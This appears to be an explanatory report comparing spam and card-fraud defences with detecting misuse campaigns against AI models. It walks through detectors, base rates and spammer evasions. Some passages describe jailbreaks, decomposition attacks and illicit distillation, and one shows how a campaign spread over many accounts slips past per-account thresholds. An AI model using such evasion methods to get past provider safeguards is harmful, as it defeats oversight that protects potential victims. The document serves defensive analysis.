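# What email spam and card fraud predict for detecting misuse campaigns against AI models

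## What do email spam, card fraud and misuse of AI models have in common?

Email spam is unwanted mail sent in bulk, mostly to sell a product or cheat the reader. Card fraud is mostly criminals paying with other people's cards or card details. Misuse of an AI model means using a system such as a chatbot to get help or material that its provider forbids, for example help breaking into computers. In each case, a company receives an enormous number of requests from strangers and handles nearly all of them automatically. Some of those strangers want something the company does not want to give them, and when it blocks one method, they try another.

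Mail providers and card networks have worked against opponents of this sort for decades. AI companies are newer to the problem and now face misuse campaigns, which are sustained efforts by one operator to get forbidden help or output from a model, often through many accounts and sometimes thousands. How far the older experience applies to AI companies depends on what each defender can see, how it can respond, and how its opponents benefit.

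### What each defender sees and decides

A mail provider judges a message before it reaches the reader, using the text, the links and some knowledge of the sender. According to Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Google's filters use the network address and domain that a message comes from, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and how users treat the mail. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute (Google, *Email that keeps your private information safe*), too many for people to judge one by one. The provider can take a few seconds to decide without bothering anyone, and it can send a doubtful message to the spam folder, where the reader can still find it.

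A card issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, has much less time. When the customer pays, the shop's request goes through a card network to the issuer, which must answer while the customer waits. In a 2019 announcement, Visa said its network examines each payment for more than 500 risk attributes in about one millisecond and sends the issuer a score. The score also draws on two years of the account's history, according to Visa (2024). The issuer then approves the payment, declines it, or flags it for a follow-up with the cardholder. Declining a good payment can also lose the issuer business. In a survey that Visa cited, 51% of cardholders who had a false decline used another card to finish the purchase.

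A model provider, the company that runs an AI model and answers requests to it, sees more content than either of the other two. It has the full request, the model's answer and usually the earlier requests from the same account. It can let the model answer, have it refuse, warn the user, or close the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, and also for breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported locations, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. But a provider can't see how an answer is used afterwards, and a locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock in the same words.

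Volume limits how closely a defender can examine each item. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, that checking every item with a large AI model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. Platforms therefore tend to run small, fast models over everything and keep the large ones for doubtful cases.

### Kinds of misuse campaign

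Some campaigns rely on a shared jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. One person finds the jailbreak and many others copy it. As a harmless example, a player might find a phrasing that makes a party-game chatbot reveal the word it is supposed to keep secret, then post that phrasing on a fan forum.

Other operators split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. For example, a pupil whose school chatbot will not write essays might ask for an outline on Monday, an opening paragraph from a friend's account on Tuesday, and so on until the essay is complete.

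Illicit distillation involves large numbers of requests that can each look ordinary. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes illicit when a company collects another company's outputs against that company's terms. For example, a firm could ask a rival's recipe assistant 100,000 ordinary cooking questions and train its own assistant on the answers.

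### Kinds of detector

A signature detector blocks exact or near copies of something already known to be bad. Once a mail filter has stored a spam advertisement, it can stop the next thousand copies with almost no extra work, but it cannot stop the first copy and may miss one with new wording. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a study of systems that detect computer break-ins, explains that a more general signature catches more variations of the same attack but also raises more false alarms. Signature detection suits shared jailbreaks because they are copies. Kath and colleagues describe one such system, LLM-Sentry, which relies on a store of malicious and harmless prompts (the texts that users send to a model). Human reviewers add new attacks to the store without having to retrain a model.

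A statistical detector scores an item by features learned from labelled examples. If past umbrella spam tended to come from week-old domains, with several links and many capital letters, a new message with those traits will score high even if nobody has sent it before. Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* recounts that banks used to depend on fixed rules, such as flagging purchases above a certain amount or denying payments from unusual places. A learned score can weigh hundreds of such hints, so a large purchase in an unusual place may still go through if everything else fits. The quality of the score depends on the labels, which somebody has to supply.

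Axelsson also discusses anomaly detection, a related method that needs no examples of bad behaviour. It learns what is normal for one user and flags departures from it. It can therefore detect new kinds of attack, but an attacker can gradually train it to treat illicit activity as normal.

A graph-based detector looks for groups of accounts linked by shared targets, timing, devices or payments. If forty new accounts on one phone all praise the same three restaurants within an hour, they stand out as a group even though each review looks ordinary. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence Pro*, which scores payments for banks, applies the idea to cards by assessing relationships across several entities, not only a single retailer's history. These links matter more than the text for detecting split tasks and illicit distillation, where a single request may contain nothing wrong. They can also mislead,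 since hundreds of unconnected people in a student residence can share one internet connection.

### Five points of comparison

How well a lesson from spam or fraud applies to AI models depends on what the attacker controls, how much each attempt costs, how many successes the attacker needs, who tells the defender which cases were bad, and how rare bad cases are.

A spammer can rewrite every word of a message but has less control over the reputation of the machines that send it. A card thief chooses the amount, the shop and the time of a purchase but can't change the cardholder's past purchases, which greatly help the issuer because they show the cardholder's honest habits. The operator of a misuse campaign controls the wording and order of the requests and how they are spread across accounts. If the operator opened those accounts, the operator also controls their history, and there may be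 no record of honest use to compare the requests with.

The cost of each additional attempt also differs. Sending one more email costs a spammer almost nothing. A card fraudster has a limited stock of cards, and the bank may cancel a card after a single suspicious purchase. A request to an AI model is free or cheap, but it requires an account, which the provider can close. Accounts are therefore the main expense of a misuse campaign, except in illicit distillation, where the operator may also pay for a very large number of answers.

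A high block rate works best against attackers who need many successes. Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If it blocks 10 million emails a minute, up to 10,000 a minute would still get through, but losing such a large share of their messages hurts spammers, who depend on volume. Card thieves need volume too. The average fraudulent card payment in Europe was worth EUR 76 in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compiled from payment firms' reports. People who misuse AI models vary in how many successes they need. A distiller needs a great many responses, so a 99% block rate would probably ruin the project, whereas a person with a jailbreak may need only one good answer and can keep trying until they get it.

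Defenders also need someone to tell them which decisions were wrong. Email readers do this by marking messages as spam or rescuing good mail from the spam folder, and Kumaran calls such feedback key to the filtering. Cardholders notice missing money. In 2024 customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in Europe and other parties bore the rest, so both had a reason to find out what had happened. When someone misuses an AI model, they receive the harmful answer they wanted, and any victim is someone else, who may never learn that a model played a part. The provider can learn of wrongful bans from users' appeals, but not of missed campaigns.

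Finally, the three problems differ greatly in how common abuse is. Spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Among 111.05 billion payments with European cards in 2024, the EBA and ECB counted 17.06 million fraudulent ones, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person.

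The rate of misuse campaigns against AI models is unclear. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and counted 1.45 million bans in the previous six months. That is an almost eightfold rise, but the number of bans does not show how common campaigns are, because it includes bans unrelated to harmful requests and omits accounts that escaped notice. One operator may also have owned thousands of the banned accounts.

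### Why rarity matters so much

The base rate is the share of all items or accounts that are actually bad, and people tend to ignore it when they judge how good a detector is. Axelsson illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

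The same sum applies to any detector. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of bad items that the detector flags) and f the false positive rate (the share of innocent items that it flags). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, then gives:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad items and flags 1% of good ones, and it scans a million items from each of three streams.

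| Stream of one million | Bad items | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, half of them spam | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| Card payments at the European rate for 2024 | 154 | 138 | about 10,000 | 1.4% |
| Accounts, ten of them in one campaign | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. It works decently for email, but it is close to useless as a reason to ban accounts, because more than a thousand innocent people would lose their accounts for each campaign account banned. Catching all ten campaign accounts would not help much, because the detector would still flag about 10,000 innocent ones. For half of its flags to be right, the detector would need a false positive rate of about nine in a million, roughly a thousandth of the rate in the example.

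Axelsson reached a similar requirement for computer break-ins, assuming a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be right. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure falls only to 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, it falls to about 2%, even if the detector misses nothing. The numbers of intrusions and records are Axelsson's guesses, but the pattern holds under any reasonable change to them. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to Axelsson that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson found that several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

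Defenders can cope with false alarms by responding mildly to a flag. A bank that is right about one flag in seventy can hardly cancel every flagged card, but it might message each cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. Defenders can also check in stages. If a second detector, as accurate as the first but independent of it, examined the 10,009 flagged accounts in the last row of the table, it would leave about 8 that belonged to the campaign and 100 that did not. A third such detector would leave about 7 campaign accounts and 1 other. Making the detectors independent is the hard part, because two that both read the text of requests will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who writes a lot about poison.

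The share of flags that are correct also depends on the size of the campaign. If the campaign used 5,000 of the million accounts, the original detector would flag 4,500 of them along with about 9,950 innocent ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be correct. A distiller who needs answers in bulk may have to use about that many accounts. Someone who wants a single answer from a jailbreak needs only one, and if the detector flags it at all, that flag will be among about ten thousand false ones.

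## How did spammers get past filters that read the message?

Early spam filters judged an email mostly by its content, which is the part the spammer controls completely. When filter makers found a feature that gave spam away, spammers changed it, and the filter makers had to find another.

### Rules and fingerprints

The simplest filters used rules written by hand, such as flagging any email that began with "Dear Friend". Such rules worked well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of a collection of spam, with 1.2% false positives. He spent about six months writing rules like this and found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch. Stricter rules also flagged more good mail.

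The anti-spam company Brightmail set up decoy mailboxes that never sent mail, so anything that arrived in them was unsolicited. From these messages it computed fingerprints, which are short codes that stand for a text, and it sent new ones to its customers every five or ten minutes, according to ClickZ's *Brightmail 4.0 Cracks Down on Spam*. A mail provider could then block the remaining copies of a mailing soon after the first ones reached a decoy.

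By about 2003 Brightmail had a million decoy addresses and claimed only one false positive per million messages, as Newman reported in *Brightmail Steps Up Fight Against Spam With Version 5.0 Release*. A signature detector can be this precise because an innocent email almost never has the same fingerprint as a spam. That precision would be enough even in the earlier example of ten campaign accounts among a million, but only if those accounts sent copies.

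Fingerprints are usually computed with a hash function, which gives a completely different code if even one character of the text changes. Spammers therefore made each copy slightly different. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, mentions spammers who altered the hidden comments in web-formatted emails, which gave the message a new fingerprint without changing what the reader saw.

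Hall, in *System and method for counteracting message filtering*, a patent assigned to the telephone company AT&T, worked out how much harder variation makes the defender's job. Suppose that some users report spam to a shared list, which then protects everyone else, and that a spammer sends out m versions of a message at random. The list can stop the whole mailing only if at least one of the reporting users receives each version. For a very large mailing, the number of reporting users needed to make this happen with probability p is about

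−m × ln(1 − p^(1/m))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% chance, the formula gives 3 reporting users if there is one version, 46 if there are ten and 686 if there are a hundred. The defenders' burden grows faster than the number of versions, and software can produce extra versions at almost no cost.

Brightmail responded by computing its signatures from the parts of a message that stayed the same. Its president told ClickZ that a single signature could cover, say, fifty versions of one scam. Version 5.0 also removed random material that spammers inserted, and it matched the web addresses in messages. About 90% of spam contained a web address, and Brightmail claimed a 97% success rate for the new rules.

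Researchers also worked on fingerprints that are similar when the messages are similar. Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues (2004) studied how to design fingerprints that spammers could not easily defeat by changing the text automatically. Engineers were still refining the idea eight years later, according to Virus Bulletin's *Automatically detecting spam at the cloud level using text fingerprints* (2012). Adding detail to a fingerprint makes it less likely to match innocent mail, but too much detail means matching takes a lot of computation.

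### The Bayesian filter

After giving up on rules, Graham wrote a program that found the telltale words by itself. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, then used the counts to compute the probability that an email containing that word was spam. Graham doubled the counts from legitimate mail to make the program less likely to mark good mail as spam. A word that appeared only in spam got a probability of 99%, one that appeared only in legitimate mail got 1%, and a new word got 40%.

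When a new email arrives, the filter selects the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 50%. If their probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the probability that the email is spam is

(p1 × p2 × … × pn) / (p1 × p2 × … × pn + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn))

This is Bayes' theorem with two simplifications. The formula treats words as independent clues, which is why people call these filters "naive" Bayesian filters. It also assumes even odds that an email is spam before looking at its words. That is roughly right for email but would be badly wrong for card payments, where fraud is very rare.

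As an example, take an email with only three telling words. The probabilities, rounded, are ones that Graham's filter had learned.

| Word | Probability of spam (p) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| valuable | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| shortest | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| All three multiplied | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |

The probability that the email is spam is 0.0406 / (0.0406 + 0.0017), or about 96%. Graham treated anything above 90% as spam, so the filter would block this email. "Shortest" is strong evidence that the email is legitimate, but the other two words outweigh it.

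Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good mail. It was trained and tested on one person's mail, which matches Graham's recommendation that each user have a separate filter. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that a Bayesian filter presented by two other researchers in 1998 caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Bayesian filters had become standard by 2004, when Yerazunis's *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* found that most of them levelled off at about that accuracy.

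Spammers first tried to disguise suspicious words, but this mostly made their messages easier to identify. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 98.48% and "V1agra" 99.98%, because ordinary emails do not use the second spelling. A misspelling helps only until the filter has seen it a few times, though there are reportedly about 1.3 sextillion legible ways to spell "Viagra". Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) proposed filters that treat an email as a sequence of characters instead of a collection of words, which makes them less sensitive to odd spellings.

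### Adding innocent words

Spammers can also leave the suspicious words alone and add innocent ones. The word "describe" had not appeared in any of Graham's 4,000 spams, so it had a spam probability of 0.01. If the spammer adds it to the example above, the two products become 0.00041 and 0.00169, and the probability of spam falls from 96% to 19%, which would be low enough for the email to be delivered. A real email has more telling words than this example, so a spammer would normally need to add more than one innocent word.

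The spammer also has to find out which words the filter treats as innocent, and random guessing rarely works. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes tests from 2004 in which adding random words to a short spam got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. In another test, the spam contained a hidden image that let the sender see when a message had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter. Mail programs can block this feedback by not loading external images.

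Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained a naive Bayesian filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. A maximum entropy filter also gives each word a weight, but it sets all the weights together to best fit the labels. They set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a rate that is high partly because users mislabelled some messages. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

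Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spam was already full of them. Spammers did much better by adding words that were far more common in public text, such as news articles, than in a public collection of spam. They did best by sending test messages to the filter and seeing which ones it blocked.

| How the spammer finds the words | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
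|---|---|---|
| Comparing public text with public spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, and using the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, and searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without attacks, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the naive Bayesian one. But attackers who could test messages against it fooled it more easily, because it gave some innocent words very large weights. A defender who compares detectors only on past data could therefore pick the one that is easier to fool.

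Lowd and Meek point out, however, that a spammer might reasonably send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, whereas even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 mailboxes. They doubted that a filter could defeat the tests by giving random wrong answers, because the spammer could repeat each test and average the results, and the wrong answers would also harm ordinary users.

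Lowd and Meek found only one remedy, which was frequent retraining. The attacks that relied on testing reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%, depending on the filter and the method. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on recent mail that included spam with the added words, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack, because the words that spammers had overused no longer counted as signs of legitimate mail. But this was a preliminary test of one scenario, and it only shows that filters can recover from words already present in the training mail. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Filters also need retraining to keep up with ordinary changes in spam, since a useful feature can become irrelevant after a few months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Enhancing the efficiency of learning-based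 spam filters* (2007).

### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter, because they sent some of the mail it learns from. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a free Bayesian filter with over 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter, perhaps every week, on all the mail its members receive. An attacker sends emails packed with ordinary words, in the simplest case an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, so the filter starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

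With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much good mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. Turning it off would let all the spam through. But an administrator might notice the attack emails because of their length. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six or seven times as many words as all the other mail combined.

Nelson and colleagues also tried blocking one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 emails they targeted.

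The paper's main defence is to test each message before training on it. The filter's owner trains small filters with and without the message and discards it if it makes the results much worse. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It did not work against the attack that targets a single email, because the damage appears only when that email arrives.

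Graham-Cumming had tested another kind of poison in 2006. Each attack email contained one meaningless eight-letter word, to fill the filter's records with so many rare words that each genuine spam word would count for less. The attack used 341,700 of these emails to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered, or more than 3,000 extra emails for each success. The filter's owner could also stop it by deleting rare words or by not training the filter on its own decisions. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. That seems right for spammers who want their advertisements delivered, but Nelson and colleagues showed that sabotaging a filter takes far fewer emails.

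### Putting the text into pictures

Spammers could put a sales pitch in a picture, which gave a Bayesian filter no words from the pitch to count. In 2003 Graham still found picture spam easy to catch, because the code that displays a picture and the web address it came from were both signs of spam. Later picture spam was harder to catch. In *new spam types*, an undated post on a Cisco forum, a mail administrator described stock promotions made up of a picture and some random words. They were getting past Brightmail even though the administrator's decoy accounts had received many copies. The pictures seemed identical, so a fingerprint of the picture itself might have caught them.

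Filter makers added software that extracts the text from pictures. Spammers then distorted the pictures, for instance by varying the colours of the letters and the background. Virus Bulletin's *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (2007) describes a program that generates such pictures with an adjustable amount of distortion. Researchers wrote it to study how the pictures affect SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. Spammers can distort a picture only so much, because customers still have to be able to read it.

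Filters also became harder to fool when they combined several kinds of evidence. SpamAssassin uses a Bayesian score based on Graham's method alongside rules that people wrote. In *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning*, Seewald (2004) adjusted the rule scores and the Bayesian part automatically. The system then misjudged a significantly smaller share of spam, while its error rate on good mail stayed comparable to a person's. If a spammer hides the text of a message, a combined filter may still catch it by its layout, its web address or the reputation of the machine that sent it.

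### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a spammer and the owner of a filter. In its tests, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered and, in the simplest version, lost one point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words was not worthwhile. The owner gained one point for each correct decision and lost one for each spam let through. For each good email blocked, the owner lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the test.

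The game starts with an ordinary naive Bayesian filter. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get each message past it, and leaves the message alone if the changes would cost more than delivery is worth. The owner can work out what the spammer would do and builds a new filter that takes it into account. For a message x′, the new filter uses

probability of receiving x′ from a spammer = sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′

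Here P(x | spam) is the probability that a spam read x before the spammer disguised it. Suppose an email contains an ordinary sales pitch and several very innocent words. The old filter lets it through because of those words. The new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spams that a sensible spammer would have disguised as this email, and the total may be high enough to block it.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams when the spammer changed nothing, and all 481 when the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spams and the ordinary filter missed 408. These results use the 10-point penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

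The new filter did so well partly because both players knew each other's costs and the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked. In the main tests, the spammer also assumed that the filter's owner would not respond. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to attack it.

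Dalvi and colleagues studied what happens when the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. They found no equilibrium, meaning a point at which neither side could do better by changing strategy alone. The filter's results alternated between two levels. When the spammer used certain innocent words heavily, the filter began to treat them as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. After a while the words looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter that allowed for the spammer's changes still beat the ordinary one in every round.

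### What each change costs the spammer

Spammers could easily change the wording, spelling and format of their messages, so every filter that relied on these features soon lost accuracy unless it was maintained. The filters were still useful because many of the changes made spam less profitable. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spammers made money only because sending was cheap, and a small fall in responses or rise in costs could put some of them out of business.

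Rewriting a message in neutral language also tends to remove what makes people respond to it. A mortgage is hard to advertise without the word "mortgage", which had a spam probability of 99.95% in Graham's filter. By 2003, the 0.3% of spam that the filter missed was mostly a line or two of bland text and a link. The reader had to click the link before seeing any sales pitch, and Graham expected each extra step to reduce responses. He also thought the link was the hardest part of the message for a spammer to change.

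Rewording probably hurts misuse campaigns against AI models less than it hurts spam campaigns. A spammer has to persuade a stranger to buy something, while someone seeking forbidden help only has to make the model understand the request. They can use dull or roundabout language as long as the answer is still useful. They also learn more from each attempt, because they see immediately when the model refuses, whereas a mail provider can put a message in the spam folder without telling the sender. Similar feedback from test messages made Lowd and Meek's attacks so effective.

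## What reduced spam once reading messages was not enough?

A spammer can change every word of an email but still needs a computer to send it from, and usually a website and a bank that will take the customers' money. Defenders therefore began to target these instead of the message. Spammers could replace some of them almost as easily as words, but replacing others took weeks and a lot of money.

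### Blocking the sending machine

Every computer that delivers an email shows the receiving server its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. A blocklist is a shared list of IP addresses that have recently sent spam. Its operator runs decoy mailboxes, like the ones Brightmail used, and lists the addresses that send mail to them. The receiving server checks the sender's address against the list and can refuse the message without reading it.

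Sender reputation turns this yes-or-no list into a score. A mail provider records how much mail each address and domain (the name after the @ sign) sends, how much of it goes to mailboxes that don't exist, and how often readers mark it as spam. The better the record, the more likely the next message is to reach the inbox rather than the spam folder.

Spammers responded to blocklists by sending from other people's computers. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), blocklists drove the creation of large botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Each computer has its own internet address, often with no history of sending spam. Spammers also sent from webmail accounts and from hijacked blocks of internet addresses (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, *Click Trajectories*).

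Kanich and colleagues studied the Storm botnet from the inside. Its sending computers got their orders from a few master servers through other infected computers. Each order contained a list of recipients, a message template and lists of words to fill it with, so a computer could send every recipient a different message. Storm thus avoided fingerprints and, for a while, blocklists.

The researchers checked one widely used blocklist, which held four to six million addresses at a time, every half hour. Of the 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list, and most of these were already there when the researchers first saw them receive orders. Of those listed later, half appeared within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted less of a computer's spam after it was listed, though some seemed to ignore such lists, and other filters may have caused part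 of the drop. Storm could make up for these losses because its own emails infected an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day.

Spammers can also send only a few emails from each address. Suppose one spam in 10,000 goes to a decoy, and a blocklist adds an address after three such emails in a day, since a single one could be an honest mistake. A computer that sends 100,000 emails will reach about ten decoys and soon be listed. If 1,000 computers each send 100 of those emails instead, each has only about one chance in six million of reaching three decoys that day. An AI company that closed accounts after three suspicious requests in a day would have the same trouble with a campaign spread over 1,000 accounts.

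There is some evidence that spammers did this. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less, or were holding back to avoid exposing another hosting company. Google inferred this from the growth of spam, without observing the botnets directly.

### Disconnecting McColo

The computers in a botnet are hard to clean up one by one, but they rely on control systems for instructions. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that in 2008 the control systems of six major botnets depended on McColo, a hosting company in California. Complaints to McColo had achieved little. After seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation, the two firms that connected it to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008.

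After the McColo shutdown, the infected computers stopped receiving commands, and spam fell by 70%, according to Google (2009). By January it had risen 156% from November. If Google measured that rise from the low point, spam was back to about 77% of its old level. It had fully recovered by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) used a security company's reputation data and also found a full recovery, although 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction.

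The fall also helped recipients less than the 70% suggests. Clayton examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 emails a day because they were addressed to nonexistent mailboxes. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Blocklist rejections also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared was therefore the kind that simple checks already stopped, and a larger share of what remained had to be caught by reading it.

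Later shutdowns achieved less. Spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Defenders then attacked the botnets themselves. In late 2009 they crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and in early 2010 they shut down or disrupted several others. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year before. The yearly comparison slightly understates the effect of these attacks, because in early 2009 spam was still recovering from the McColo shutdown. Still, Google concluded that spammers who lost a botnet would "buy, rent, or deploy another".

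### Checking the sender's name

A blocklist identifies suspect machines, but it does not show whether the name on a message is genuine. Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now deal with this by using the internet's public directory of domains, where a bank that owns bank.example, for instance, can publish information about that domain.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a bank can publish a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them.

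DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the receiving server confirm that the bank's domain signed a message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. The bank's mail server uses a secret key to compute a digital signature and attaches it to the message. The receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key from the bank's directory entry.

Neither of these checks ensures that the domain it verifies matches the one in the "From" line, which the reader sees. A fraudster who owns cheat.example could pass both for that domain and still write bank.example in the "From" line. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the receiving server checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. If it doesn't, the server looks up the bank's published policy, in which the bank can ask it to do nothing, treat the message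 as suspicious or reject it.

For years many legitimate senders did not adopt these standards, so mail providers could not reject everything that failed them. In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%, and announces stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. Yahoo adopted similar rules, as did Microsoft for its consumer mail services in 2025.

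Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a sender who reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, though their DMARC policy may be "none", which requests no action against mail that fails the check. Their marketing emails must let readers unsubscribe with one click. They should also keep the share of messages that readers report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. In November 2025 Google began to enforce the rules more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

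Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services and took the figures from a news report. The figures measure unauthenticated mail rather than spam, and a spammer can pass every check by buying a domain and setting up all three standards on it.

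Even so, authentication makes it harder for spammers to exploit another sender's reputation. Once a message carries a verified domain, readers' complaints count against that domain, and a spammer who abandons it must start again without a good record. Starting again is still easy for a spammer who has many cheap domains and sends fewer than 5,000 messages a day from each.

### What spam earns

Whether such costs matter depends on how much a spammer earns from each email. Kanich and colleagues measured this by running computers that acted as relays in Storm. When instructions to send spam passed through these relays, the researchers changed the links in the emails to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Storm would have sent the emails anyway. The copy of the online pharmacy recorded who tried to buy something but did not collect card details. The pharmacy campaign ran over 26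 days in spring 2008.

| Stage | Number of emails | Share of those sent |
|---|---|---|
| Storm sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Recipients' mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Recipients clicked through to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Recipients tried to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, which is a little under $100 each and about $8 for every million emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million at the time, so an advertiser who hired them would have spent about ten times what the pharmacy took in. The advertiser would have recovered even less than the pharmacy took in, because advertisers typically received only about half of each sale as commission.

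Yet Storm kept advertising the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves and so paid nobody to send the emails. The pharmacy emails went to almost exactly the same mix of mail domains as the emails that spread Storm, which only its owners would have sent. The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the pharmacy's sales at about $7,000 a day. They warned that they had studied only one botnet and one set of campaigns. If they were right, though, the profit margin was thin, and a new defence could make this kind of spam unprofitable.

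### The break-even condition

An attacker makes money only if

v × p > c + R / n

where v is what a success is worth, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is the cost of an attempt. R is the cost of replacing an identity, such as an infected computer, a domain or an account, and n is the number of attempts an identity lasts before the defender blocks it.

In Storm's pharmacy campaign, v was about $49 after the pharmacy's half and p was about one in 12.4 million, so a million emails earned about $4 on average. If Storm's owners paid almost nothing to send them, c was close to zero, and the cost of infected computers determined whether the campaign made a profit. Levchenko and colleagues found that infected computers sold for about 20 cents each in Western countries and a cent or less in Asia. At those prices, which date from a few years after the campaign, a Western computer would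 have to send about 51,000 emails to pay for itself, and an Asian one no more than about 2,500.

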